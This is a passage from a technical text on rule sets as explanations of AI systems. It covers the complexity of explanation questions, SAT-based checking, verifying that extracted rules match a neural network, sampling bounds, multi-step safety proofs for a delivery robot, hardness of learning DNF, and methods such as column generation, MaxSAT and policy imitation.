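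Another way to explain a decision is to give the fewest changes that would reverse it. Turning a "no" into a "yes" requires one rule to fire, so the number of changes needed is the smallest number of false literals in any rule. Suppose the robot is driving down an empty corridor with a full battery. The first and third rules each have two false literals and the second has one, so the smallest change is a sensor fault. That answer is correct but not much use to someone who wants to stop the robot, because stepping in front of it is much easier, even though it changes two predicates.

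Turning a "yes" into a "no" means breaking every rule that fires without making another one fire. If all five of the robot's predicates are true, this takes three changes, one for each rule, because the rules share no predicates. Finding the fewest changes is hard when rules share predicates. Suppose an alarm sounds if the rooms at both ends of any corridor are unlocked. Each corridor gives a rule of width two, and locking one room can break several rules. Finding the fewest rooms to lock is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

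With negations, it can be hard even to tell whether any change to a situation would change the rule set's answer. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, prove this by negating a SAT problem to get a rule set and adding one rule that fires when every predicate, including a new one, is true. The rule set's answer is then "yes" when every predicate is true, and it is "no" in some other situation exactly when the SAT problem has a solution.

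Short rule sets can be checked in practice. An input that satisfies none of ten three-literal rules must make at least one literal false in each, and there are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one literal from every rule.

Audemard and colleagues consider nine questions, including how many situations get a given answer and whether a feature matters. They prove that all nine are easy to answer for decision trees and hard for DNF rule sets, random forests and neural networks. By this standard, rule sets are as unintelligible as networks, but the standard requires a method that works for both "yes" and "no", and one of the two is often easy for a rule set. The network results follow from those in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for multilayer perceptrons, the basic kind of layered network.

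| Question | Rule set | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer ever "yes" when B holds? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is the answer always "yes" when B holds? | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| What are the fewest changes from "no" to "yes"? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What are the fewest changes from "yes" to "no"? | NP-hard | fast | NP-complete |

A predicate that appears nowhere in the rules cannot affect the decision, but one that does appear may still have no effect. For example, "person ahead" has no effect in "(person ahead AND closer than 2 m) OR (no person ahead AND closer than 2 m)". This can be hard to detect in a long rule set.

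Decision trees give fast answers but can be much longer than rule sets. In the previous section's aircraft example, ten rules are enough to describe "do not depart", but a decision tree needs at least 1,024 paths to "depart", because those paths form a rule set for "depart" and any such set needs at least 1,024 rules.

### SAT solvers and impossible situations

*SAT solvers* are programs that either find a solution to a SAT problem or prove that there is none. They suit rule sets well. To ask whether the answer is always "yes" when B holds, one asks the solver for a situation in which B holds and every rule fails. "This rule fails" is an OR of negated literals, which is exactly the format that solvers accept. To ask whether the robot always stops when the battery is low and it is at its dock, for example, one gives the solver these conditions:

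- battery low
- at dock
- no person ahead OR not closer than 2 m
- no sensor fault
- battery not low OR not at dock

The last condition contradicts the first two, so there is no such situation and the robot always stops.

Siala and colleagues used a SAT solver to look for conflicts and redundancies in 736 rule sets and trees that standard tools had learned from data. Only 57 exceeded the one-hour limit on a personal computer. Rule sets from a tool called Orange had 175 rules on average, and testing all their literals for redundancy took about 10 seconds. Trees from scikit-learn that predict numbers had only 70 rules on average, but the same test took about 15 minutes. These averages leave out the cases that ran out of time. Most of these models were therefore easier to check than the theoretical worst case, but the number of rules is a poor guide to how long a check will take.

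A solver also needs constraints that rule out impossible combinations of predicates. If the rules include both "closer than 2 m" and "closer than 3 m", the solver may return a counterexample in which an obstacle is closer than 2 m but not closer than 3 m. Adding the constraint "closer than 3 m OR not closer than 2 m" prevents this. Siala and colleagues generate such constraints automatically from the thresholds in the rules. Other constraints require knowledge of the subject, such as their example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000.

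Constraints can also lead to explanations that cite a feature the classifier does not use. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, analyse a classifier that uses only one of two linked features. For example, suppose a clinic offers an X-ray to anyone who is not pregnant, and the constraint is that only women can be pregnant. For a male patient, "is a man" is then a sufficient reason, since every man can have the X-ray, although the clinic's rule does not mention sex. Cooper and Amgoud therefore prefer reasons that cover more of the possible situations. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, so it replaces "is a man". However, such explanations take more computation to find.

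A false constraint is dangerous because it can hide a real failure. The constraint has to hold for the values the software computes, which can differ from the facts. A robot cannot be at its dock and in the lift at the same time. But if separate sensors supply the predicates "at dock" and "in lift" and one sensor breaks, the software can compute both as true, and a proof that ruled out this combination would not cover it.

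### Does a proof about the rules hold for the network?

If the rules only describe a trained network, a proof about them applies to the network only where the two agree. The robot's rules guarantee a stop whenever there is a sensor fault. Proving the same for the network requires showing that it agrees with the rules in every situation with a fault. Checking the 32 combinations of predicate values would not be enough, because the network receives raw measurements and each combination covers a vast number of them.

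Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, works out how hard this kind of check is. The statements to check have the form

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where N(x) is the network's output, φ is a condition on the input, and ψ is a condition on the output. In the simplest type, both conditions combine intervals for single numbers, such as "speed at least 0.4 AND distance below 0.8". Other types allow slanted boundaries or M-of-N conditions, or require the output not to fall when certain inputs rise. Checking a whole DNF rule set takes one statement for each rule, "if this rule fires, the network stops", and a final one, "if no rule fires, the network does not stop".

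Wurm assumes that the network has no loops and computes without rounding errors. Each unit uses the ReLU function, so it outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Under these assumptions, checking a statement of any of these types is coNP-complete. The same holds for simpler networks in which all signals are 0 or 1, except for one variant of the last type, which Wurm does not define for them.

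The hardness proof turns a SAT problem into a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

1. Each variable gets one unit that is positive only when its input is above one half ("true") and another that is positive only when it is below one half ("false"). The two are never positive together.
2. Each of the q ORs gets a unit that adds up the values for its literals and limits the total to 1.
3. The output unit adds up those q values and subtracts q − 1, so it reaches 1 only if all of them equal 1.

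Some input achieves this exactly when the SAT problem has a solution. The statement "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the problem has no solution, so a fast method for checking such statements would also solve SAT quickly.

Wurm shows that the problem is in coNP by describing a counterexample as a list of which units are active. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds a matching input or shows that none exists. Finding the right pattern is the hard part, because 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

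Wurm also proves that if a network's output is a number, no finite set of interval, slanted or M-of-N rules can determine it completely, unless the output is constant, because one can always shift the function slightly without breaking any of the rules. This argument applies only to continuous outputs, so a network that only chooses between "stop" and "drive on" can still have an exact rule set.

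There were earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, although Wurm knew of none. *Extracting Rules from Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) extracts rules by propagating rule-like constraints through a network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules about the units inside a network and checks them with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. The tool uses Marabou to search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different label. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, the tool repeats the search on a smaller region, if necessary shrinking it to a single recorded input, where the rule is certain to hold. A rule reported as "proved" may therefore be proved only for a small region or a single input.

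One of their examples shows why a proof is worth having. A rule for the digit 2 matched 917 training images of handwritten digits, and the network classified all of them correctly. On new images that matched the rule, the network was right only 94.7% of the time.

Exact agreement is easier to prove when the set of inputs is small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares short programs with parts of transformers, the type of network that most language models use. One task, choosing the quotation mark that closes a quotation, had only 128 possible inputs in a model with about 8,000 parameters, so testing them all proved that the model and the program agreed. Somani then did the same for 1,280 prompts on a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but first had to alter the network, partly by replacing some of its components with programs. The proof covers only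 the altered network and those prompts, and Somani gives a counterexample from outside the set. A later section describes networks built for translation into rules, including a discretised one that researchers proved equal to its program.

### Testing on random cases

If a proof is out of reach, one can compare the network with the rules on random situations. Suppose they disagree in a share ε of all situations. Then the probability that n independent samples contain no disagreement is

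$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a rule set and a network disagree on a fraction ε of cases, the probability of finding no disagreement in n independently sampled cases is (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.05, so an engineer who finds no disagreement in 3,000 cases can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. In general, showing that the rate is below ε at this confidence level takes about 3/ε cases, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million, regardless of the network's size.

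Tolerating some disagreements makes the test more expensive. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes a method that fits state machines to black-box networks and accepts a machine if it disagrees with the network on few enough random cases. The number of cases comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

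Here γ is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million cases, 500 times as many as the test with no disagreements.

Both guarantees apply only to the distribution that the samples came from. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this explicit by defining fidelity as agreement under a stated distribution, which can differ from the one that produced the surrogate's training data. If one situation in 100,000 involves a sensor fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing no faults. The network might drive on every time a sensor failed, and the test would probably not reveal it. The engineer has to sample situations with faults separately to check for this.

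The samples also have to be independent. At ten decisions a second, 3,000 consecutive decisions cover only five minutes, perhaps in a single corridor. If the engineer finds a disagreement and repairs the rules, the next test needs new situations, since the repaired rules will fit the old ones.

### Safety over many steps

All the checks so far concern one decision at a time. "The robot chooses to stop whenever a person is ahead and something is closer than 2 m" follows directly from the first rule. "The robot never hits anyone" does not, because it also depends on what happens after the decision. If the robot moves at speed v, takes a time τ to react and slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

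$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 1 m/s², that is 2.2 m. The robot obeys its rule perfectly and still hits a person who is standing still. With brakes twice as strong it needs only 1.2 m, but then it collides with someone who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, since that person covers another 1.65 m before the robot has come to rest.

A proof about many steps therefore needs a model of the environment, which gives the situations that can follow each action. For a situation s and an action a, call this set T(s, a). One standard method is to find a set of situations S that includes every starting situation and no collisions, and then to prove that the policy π never leaves it:

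$$\text{if } s \in S \text{ and } s' \in T(s, \pi(s)), \text{ then } s' \in S$$

If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps by induction. If the person is standing still, S could contain every situation where the gap is larger than the robot's stopping distance at its current speed. The 2 m rule fails this test with the weaker brakes, because at full speed the robot keeps driving until the gap is too short to stop in. When nobody can find a suitable S, a solver can check a fixed number of steps, using a separate copy of the predicates for each one. Checking ten seconds of the robot's decisions would take 100 copies, or 500 predicates, plus whatever is needed to model speeds and positions.

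Decision trees are convenient for proofs of this kind, and researchers have verified tree policies from VIPER, an imitation method described in a later section. Such a proof carries over to a network only if the network agrees with the rules at every step. If a network disagrees with its rules in 0.1% of decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one disagreement in 1,000 decisions is 63%. The first disagreement may lead to situations that nobody sampled.

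The model of the environment can be wrong too. If it assumes that people in the corridor walk no faster than 1.5 m/s, the proof does not cover a child who runs.

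## Finding rule sets in labelled data: learning theory and benchmark tests

The earlier sections took the rule set as given, but usually it has to be found in *labelled data*, a list of situations with an answer for each. The answers may be outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, or the decisions of a trained system that the rules should describe. The search can fail because wrong rule sets fit the examples by chance, or because there are too many candidates to find the right one. For short rule sets, the second problem is much worse than the first.

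### How many examples a short rule set needs

Much of the theory builds on *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys work on this model. A learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis whose error rate on new cases from the same distribution is at most ε.

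Suppose the learner considers a finite collection H of rule sets, one of which is exactly right. As with the random tests in the previous section, a rule set whose error exceeds ε fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such rule set in H fits them all is therefore at most

$$|H|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m \;\le\; |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a number of examples that is always enough:

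$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The 1.3 million possible rules of width three over 100 predicates give at most (1.3 million)⁵ sets of five rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 70.4. For 1% error at 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the formula gives about 7,300 examples. Testing a single rule set fixed in advance would take only 300. The other 7,000 are needed because the rule set is chosen after seeing the data. Ten times as many predicates would raise the total only to about 10,800, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of possible rule sets.

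This bound assumes that some rule set in the collection fits perfectly. If none does, the learner has to compare error rates, and the previous section's Hoeffding bound applies instead. About 370,000 examples then suffice to estimate every candidate's error to within one percentage point. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this can cancel the statistical advantage of a small, readable collection, because a larger collection may need fewer examples if it contains a nearly perfect classifier and its readable part does not. Their analysis assumes that nobody used the training data to decide which classifiers count as readable.

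### Why a restriction on form makes the search harder

An engineer can often collect 7,300 examples, but there are about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of five rules to check against them. Checking a billion sets a second would take about a trillion years, so a useful method has to avoid trying them all.

A single rule is easy to learn. The learner starts with a rule that contains every predicate and its negation, then removes every literal that is false in any "yes" example. The remaining literals include all those of the true rule, so the learned rule never labels a "no" case "yes", and with enough examples it rarely misses a "yes".

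No such method is likely to exist for three rules. Servedio explains why with a puzzle equivalent to this one. A host wants to seat guests at three tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. This is the graph 3-colouring problem, which is NP-complete. The corresponding learning problem has one predicate for each guest. It has a "yes" example for each guest, in which only that guest's predicate is false, and a "no" example for each quarrelling pair, in which only their two predicates are false.

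If a seating plan exists, three rules fit these examples. Each table gets a rule that lists the predicates of everyone who sits elsewhere. The rule for a guest's own table fires on that guest's example, and no rule fires on a quarrelling pair's example, because the two sit apart. Conversely, three rules that fit the examples give a seating plan in which each guest sits at the table of a rule that fires on that guest's example. If this plan put a quarrelling pair at the same table, that table's rule would fire on both guests' examples, so it could contain neither of their predicates and no negations. It would therefore also fire on the pair's example, which has the label "no".

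A fast learner that always found three consistent rules when they existed would therefore solve the seating problem. Pitt and Valiant concluded in the 1980s that no PAC learner can output three rules in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of predicates. Their conclusion assumes, as is standard, that even randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly.

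The same decisions become easy to learn if the learned description can take another form. At least one of three rules holds if and only if every way of picking one literal from each rule includes a true literal. Three rules are therefore equivalent to an AND of ORs of three literals each. With 100 predicates, there are about 1.3 million such ORs. A computer can treat each OR as a new predicate and use the crossing-out method to learn one long rule over them.

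Dziugaite and colleagues use this case to show that a demand for readability can make a feasible learning problem infeasible. The AND of ORs decides correctly, but it may contain many thousands of ORs, and compressing it into a few rules is again hard. The larger class also raises the sample bound, from about 33,000 examples for three rules of any width over 100 predicates to about 90 million for ANDs of these ORs.

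Letting the learner use some extra rules does not help much. Pitt and Valiant proved that, under the same assumption, a learner cannot efficiently find a set of 17 rules that matches a set of ten, even if the ten contain no negations. A later result in Servedio's survey is stronger. If a set of two rules fits the data perfectly, no polynomial-time learner that outputs at most 100 rules can guarantee even 51% accuracy.

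All of these proofs need wide rules. If every rule has at most three literals, the learner can list all the candidates, delete each one that fires on a "no" example, and then repeatedly pick the rule that covers the most remaining "yes" examples. If five rules are enough, one of them always covers at least a fifth of the remainder, so each pick leaves at most four fifths. With 72,000 examples, at most 51 picks cover everything, and the sample is also large enough to satisfy the sample bound for 51 rules. This greedy method is fast for narrow rules, but it may return ten times as many rules as necessary. At width ten, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ candidates, which is too many to list.

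### Rule sets with many wide rules

Valiant also asked whether a polynomial-time method could learn every rule set of moderate size if its answer could take any form. Nobody has found one. The fastest known method for rule sets with many rules comes from Klivans and Servedio, who showed that for any set of s rules over n predicates there is a polynomial that is positive when the answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no". Its degree is at most about n^(1/3) log s, and linear programming can find such a polynomial from examples. The running time is

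$$2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/3} \log s)}$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The output is a weighted sum of a vast number of products, so nobody could read it as rules. According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), nobody had improved on this running time in more than two decades.

There may be no polynomial-time method for learning DNF rules from labelled data. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2016 that none exists if it is hard to certify that typical random SAT problems have no solution. Their result applies whatever form the learner's output takes, whereas Pitt and Valiant's applies only to learners that must output rules. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) also relies on two other assumptions that lead to the same conclusion, one of them from work published in 2025.

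Learning is easier if the predicates are independent and each is true half the time. Wide rules then hardly ever fire, as shown in an earlier section, so a learner can ignore them. Verbeurgt used this in 1990 to learn rule sets in time n^O(log(n/ε)), which is slightly more than polynomial.

Many learning methods use only averages over the data, such as the correlation between a combination of predicates and the answer. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) proves that no such method can learn all rule sets in polynomial time, even when the predicates behave like independent fair coin flips and the rules contain no negations. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but it does not cover methods that examine individual cases.

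The method for three-way ORs adds features and then fits a simple function of them. Learning from averages can work even where this method would need too many features. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) describes a family of rule sets that a learner can find from a polynomial number of averages under any distribution, although no polynomial-sized list of features is enough to express every member of the family as a weighted sum with a cut-off.

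### What changes if the learner can ask questions

Learning is easier when the learner can choose a situation and get its label. This is possible with a trained model, which produces an output for any input, but not with a hospital's records. In principle, it is therefore easier to find rules for a model than for the events it predicts.

The delivery robot shows how much questions help. Its rules have no negations, so we can use a method by Angluin. We start with a situation in which the robot stops, such as one where all five predicates are true. We switch the predicates to false one at a time, and restore a predicate if switching it makes the robot drive on. The robot still stops without "person ahead", "closer than 2 m" and "sensor fault", but it drives on without "battery low" or without "at dock". After five questions we have its third rule, with no unnecessary literals. We then look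 for a stop that this rule does not cover and repeat the process, which gives the other two rules in two more rounds.

Random testing supplies the unexplained stops that the method requires. Once a long run of random cases contains none, the formula from the previous section bounds the remaining error. For any monotone rule set, the total time is polynomial in the number of predicates and rules.

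Servedio explains that monotone rule sets are essentially as hard to learn as any others when the learner cannot ask questions, because one can rename every negated literal as a new predicate. This argument fails if questions are allowed, since the learner could ask about cases in which a predicate and its renamed negation are both true.

For rule sets with negations, Jackson gave a polynomial-time method in the 1990s that uses questions and assumes the predicates behave like independent fair coin flips. Feldman later extended efficient learning with questions to independent predicates that are true with other frequencies, as *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) recounts. Jackson's method returns a weighted vote over parity functions, which are among the worst functions to write as rules, instead of a rule set. Feldman also proved that producing an actual rule set remains infeasible in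 general even with questions, under the same assumption as Pitt and Valiant's result.

*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a random walk that starts from a "yes" example and flips predicates at random, undoing any flip that changes the answer to "no". If the robot has stopped because of a sensor fault, the other predicates soon take random values while the fault remains. Comparing the ends of several walks shows which literals never change, and those form a rule. The difficulty is that a walk can move from situations covered by one rule into situations covered by another.

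Alman and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution, their method produces a list of candidates that very probably includes at least one of the true rules. If all the rules have the same or nearly the same width, their method can learn the whole set, and its output is a rule set only modestly longer than the true one. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem. Earlier methods that ask questions took time that doubled with each additional rule. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) speeds up exact learning with questions.

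A real network is harder to query than this theory assumes, because its input is raw data such as camera images, not predicate values. Some combinations of predicate values match no possible image, and others match many images to which the network responds differently.

### Column generation

Real data also contains errors and cases that the predicates cannot distinguish, which in the worst case makes even a single rule hard to find. Servedio cites a proof that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a rule that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some rule is right on 99% of them. Practical methods therefore rely on data that is easier than the worst case.

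One of the best-documented of these methods is column generation, which Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, applied to rule sets. They treat the choice of rules as an *integer program*, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each possible rule k, the variable wₖ is 1 if the rule set includes it and 0 otherwise. For each "yes" example i, ξᵢ is 1 if no chosen rule fires on it. The program is

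$$\min \; \sum_{i \in \text{yes}} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in \text{no}} \; \sum_{k \text{ fires on } i} w_k$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \text{ fires on } i} w_k \ge 1 \;\; (i \in \text{yes}), \qquad \sum_k c_k w_k \le C$$

The first sum counts missed "yes" examples. The second counts each time a rule wrongly fires on a "no" example, so an example on which three rules fire adds three to the sum. This measure is called the *Hamming loss*. Lawless and colleagues explain that counting each such example only once would require a separate constraint for each pair of a "no" example and a rule that fires on it.

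The last constraint keeps the rule set short. A rule's complexity cₖ is one plus its number of literals, and the total complexity of the selected rules may not exceed C. The delivery robot's rules have a total complexity of eight. An engineer can lower C to get a shorter description and add other requirements as further constraints. For example, Lawless and colleagues limit how much error rates may differ between groups of people.

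The program has one variable for every possible rule, which is far too many to write down. Column generation begins with a few rules and adds others only when they would help:

1. Solve the program for the current rules, allowing fractional values such as half a rule. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.
2. Read off the prices that come with the solution. Each "yes" example has a price μᵢ, the amount by which the loss would fall if that example no longer needed covering. Complexity has a price λ, the amount by which the loss would fall if C rose by one.
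3. Search for a missing rule that is worth more than it costs. This search is the *pricing problem*.
4. Add the rule and return to the first step. When no missing rule would help, solve the program again with whole numbers, using only the rules collected so far.

The pricing problem looks for the rule with the lowest *reduced cost*:

$$(\text{number of "no" examples it fires on}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{"yes" examples it fires on}} \mu_i \;+\; \lambda c$$

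Suppose a rule with three literals fires on two "no" examples and on ten "yes" examples with a dual value of 0.5 each, and the dual value for complexity is 0.3. The rule's reduced cost is 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 4 = −1.8, which is negative, so adding the rule can improve the solution. The pricing problem is also an integer program, but it is much smaller because its variables only represent which literals the new rule contains.

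This method can also show how close a rule set is to the best possible one. Allowing fractions can only lower the loss, so the linear program's final value is a lower bound. If that value is 41.3, no rule set within the complexity limit has a loss below 42, and one with a loss of 45 is at most three away from the best. If the process stops early, a weaker bound still holds. Every rule has a complexity of at least two, so at most C/2 rules could still enter, and none can improve the value by more than the size of the lowest reduced cost. With C = 20 and a lowest reduced cost of −0.5, a current value of 41.3 gives a bound of 41.3 − 5 = 36.3, which rounds up to 37. These bounds apply only to the loss on the training examples, not to how well the rules do on new cases.

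Dash and colleagues proved optimality only on smaller datasets, with up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred yes-or-no features. On larger datasets they set time limits, searched random samples of the data and used a heuristic that considered rules of at most five literals. Later work has used the method, including the work on models of annotators described in a later section.

A test on 15 public datasets, mostly small tables of medical, financial or physical measurements, compared column generation with RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Average accuracy on new cases was 86.4% for column generation, 86.0% for RIPPER and 86.7% for random forests. On several of the larger datasets, column generation needed much shorter rule sets than RIPPER. For predicting the success of a bank's marketing calls, both methods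 reached 90% accuracy, with a rule set complexity of 10 for column generation and 56 for RIPPER.

The clearest success was on a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where column generation reached 100% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for random forests. The rule sets that column generation found had a complexity of 32, exactly enough for eight rules of three squares each, one for every winning line.

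Other datasets hardly tested the methods. On a dataset of liver patients, two of the competing rule learners returned no rules, which is the same as always answering "no". They scored 71.5%, higher than every other method, including random forests.

### Learning rules with a MaxSAT solver

Another approach gives the whole problem to a solver. *MaxSAT* is a variant of SAT in which some conditions are compulsory and others carry weights, and the solver minimizes the total weight of the conditions it breaks. Ghosh and Meel (2020), in *IMLI*, look for the formula R that minimizes

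$$(\text{number of literals in } R) \;+\; \lambda \, (\text{number of errors})$$

If the error weight λ is 10, one error counts as much as ten literals. One set of variables records which literals each part of the formula contains, and another records which examples the formula misclassifies. For each example, a hard constraint requires the formula to classify it correctly unless the solver has marked it as an error. The method learns an AND of ORs, but swapping the "yes" and "no" labels before learning and negating the learned formula gives a rule set.

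The MaxSAT problem grows with the product of the numbers of examples, features and rules. An earlier version of the method ran out of time on most datasets with more than a few hundred examples. Ghosh and Meel therefore split the data into parts and solve them one after another. For each part, the objective includes a small penalty for every literal added to or removed from the previous formula. In their tests, this made the method up to a thousand times faster with no loss of accuracy. However, solving each part optimally does not guarantee a formula that is optimal for all the data.

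### A model trained to write rules for new data

The methods described so far start a new search for every dataset. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) instead trained a neural network to produce rules for data it had never seen. The network learned from about four million artificial problems, each with a random set of up to six rules over 6 to 12 predicates and 24 to 48 labelled examples. Each problem also included three misleading features that were correlated with the answer in one half of the examples and inversely correlated in the other.

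The network receives 18 statistics for each literal, such as how often the literal is true among the "yes" examples and among the "no" examples. It never receives the names of the predicates. Another component recovers which examples each literal covers. The network then takes a few milliseconds to fill eight slots, each of which can hold one rule.

Phua tested the method on 14 public datasets, converting each numerical feature into a yes-or-no feature for whether the value was above the median. The rules were derived from about 20% of each dataset and tested on the other 80%. The other methods were trained separately on each dataset.

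| Method | What it produces | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | sum of one curve per feature, plus some pairs | 82.7% |
| XGBoost | many decision trees, each correcting earlier ones | 82.2% |
| Neural DNF, trained on each dataset | rule set | 81.6% |
| FIGS | sum of a few small trees | 80.8% |
| Decision tree | tree | 79.8% |
| RuleFit | weighted rules | 78.5% |
| RIPPER | rule list | 75.5% |
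| LightGBM | many decision trees | 75.4% |
| Phua's network, no retraining | rule set | 69.7% |

Some of these averages are misleading. LightGBM had exactly the same score in every repetition on eight datasets, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every example in them. RIPPER and RuleFit both scored 20.6% on a hepatitis dataset where always predicting the more common class scores 79.4%, so they apparently always predicted the less common one.

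On four datasets, Phua's network was less accurate than LightGBM, which apparently gave the same answer for every input. For tic-tac-toe, for example, the network scored 56.6% and LightGBM scored 65.3%. One of the network's rules for that game requires that the centre square is X, that it is not O, and that the square to its left is not X. The second condition follows from the first, and the rule describes no winning line.

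The network did better on problems like those it was trained on. It was the most accurate method on a diabetes dataset with eight features, though its 68.0% accuracy was only about three points higher than always giving the same answer. It was also robust to wrong labels. In an artificial test with 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 70% for RIPPER and a decision tree. Still, training a network to write rules in general is not yet a substitute for searching for rules on each dataset.

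### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rule sets seem to lose little accuracy on these tables. Column generation was 0.3 points behind random forests on average, but the gap grows to one point without a dataset about musk molecules, on which the forests did badly. In Phua's comparison, the rule sets from a neural DNF network (described in a later section) were about one point behind the best method.

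Both comparisons favour the rules in one respect, because Dash and colleagues gave all methods the same yes-or-no features, with at most a handful of thresholds for each numerical variable. A random forest normally chooses its own thresholds, so the tests do not measure what is lost by turning numbers into yes-or-no features.

The protection against overfitting that Dziugaite and colleagues describe also matters most on small datasets, because more data reduces this benefit but not the harm of excluding good classifiers. In the 2018 tests, random forests beat column generation by 1.2 to 1.7 points on three of the six larger datasets, and column generation was ahead on the other three.

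The most accurate rule sets were not always readable either. Two of those from column generation had an average complexity of 124. In predicting high income, column generation reached 83.5% accuracy with a complexity of 88, while a competing method reached 83.0% with a complexity of 15. Most people trying to understand the decisions would give up half a point of accuracy for a rule set one sixth as long.

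### Several rule sets that fit equally well

A rule set that fits the data well is rarely the only one. The engineer's log of the delivery robot is missing 18 combinations, and the robot could either stop or not stop in each, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 policies fit the log. If the robot went to its dock only when its battery was low, "at dock" fits the log as well as "battery low AND at dock", and a learner biased toward short rules will output "at dock".

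The choice of rules can depend on the arbitrary order of the examples. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (Aiolli, Bergamin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that begins with a rule matching one "yes" example in every detail. For each further "yes" example, it loosens an existing rule by dropping the conditions that the example fails, unless the loosened rule would also match a "no" example. If no existing rule can be loosened this way, it adds a new one. If the labels contain no contradictions, the resulting rules fit all the data, whatever the order.

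Aiolli and colleagues used this variety by running the method many times and combining the rule sets by vote. The combination predicted better than a single rule set but was no longer easy to read. They also pooled the rules from all T runs and answered "yes" when more than T/2 of them fired. This keeps the individual rules visible, but the decision now depends on a threshold, so no single rule is sufficient for a "yes".

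The sample bound limits how often the candidates can disagree. It applies to every rule set in the collection at once, so with 7,300 examples, every consistent set of five rules very probably errs in at most 1% of cases. Any two of them can then disagree in at most 2% of cases, but their conditions can still be entirely different if the predicates are closely correlated. In a milder example from Phua's artificial tests, where the true rule set had four rules of width three, the network found a logically equivalent set in only 24% of cases, although its predictions on these tests were at least 85% accurate.

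The choice among accurate rule sets matters more for describing a model than for predicting outcomes. A bank that wants to know who will repay a loan can use any of them, although some applicants will get a different answer depending on which one it picks. Someone who wants to know why a trained model refuses loans needs the rule set that also matches the model's behaviour outside the data. If the model is still available, a solver can find a case where two rule sets disagree, and the model's answer there eliminates at least one of them. An analyst who has only a record of past decisions can at most report which conditions all the accurate rule sets share.

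## Experiments that extract rule sets from trained policies by imitation

Researchers can give a trained policy any situation and record the action it chooses. *Imitation learning* uses these situation-action pairs to build a second policy that behaves like the first. If the second policy is a decision tree or a rule set, people can read it and use solvers to check it. In many experiments, the second policy earned nearly as much reward as the first. It is less clear how often the two make the same decisions, because some of the best-known experiments report only the reward.

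### TREPAN

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, an early extraction method, in the mid-1990s. It builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, using only the network's outputs. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and has the network classify them. It first extends the branches where it can gain the most fidelity, which are those that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network.

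The tests in TREPAN's trees can be M-of-N tests, such as "are at least 3 of these 5 conditions true?". This keeps the trees small, but converting them into DNF can produce many rules. The committee vote from an earlier section can be written as one M-of-N test, "at least 6 of these 11", but it takes 462 rules in DNF.

### VIPER

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN for classifiers. Copies of policies have the added problem, mentioned in the first section, that they can drift into situations the original never visits. DAGGER, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, deals with this by letting the copy act and recording what the original would have done in each situation the copy reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAGGER to take account of how much each mistake would cost. Their method, VIPER, repeats four steps:

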